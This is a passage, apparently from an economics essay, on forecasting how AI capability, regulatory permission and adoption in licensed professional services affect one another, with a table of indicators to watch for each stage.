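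The three estimates affect each other. Better AI increases the economic losses from a ban, which gives people a reason to campaign against it. People who get used to supervised AI may come to trust it without supervision, but the professionals who are paid to supervise it may defend the rule that requires them. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance that AI will be permitted at a particular level of ability, and update the estimate as that level changes.

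Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence would require a reassessment. Their examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both are signs of capability, and a forecaster of economic effects also needs signs of the other stages.

| Stage | What to watch | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Trials on current patients and clients, including the cost of checking | AI is ready for work that tests on past cases can't settle |
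| Permission | Pilots that other states copy, payment for unsigned work, and insurers that drop their AI exclusions | A barrier is weakening; a national change would matter most |
| Use | Share of working hours, and the number of services AI provides without a signature | People are relying on AI, and not only trying it |
| All of them | Prices and spending in regulated services compared with the rest of the economy | Rising relative prices suggest that these services are limiting growth |

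The last row follows from the formula, in which the barred activities' share of spending rises from 30 to 81 percent as everything else gets cheaper. Regulated services have become relatively expensive for many other reasons, so a rising share alone would be weak evidence that the barriers matter. Clearer evidence would be a price that falls to the cost of the required person's time and then stops falling.
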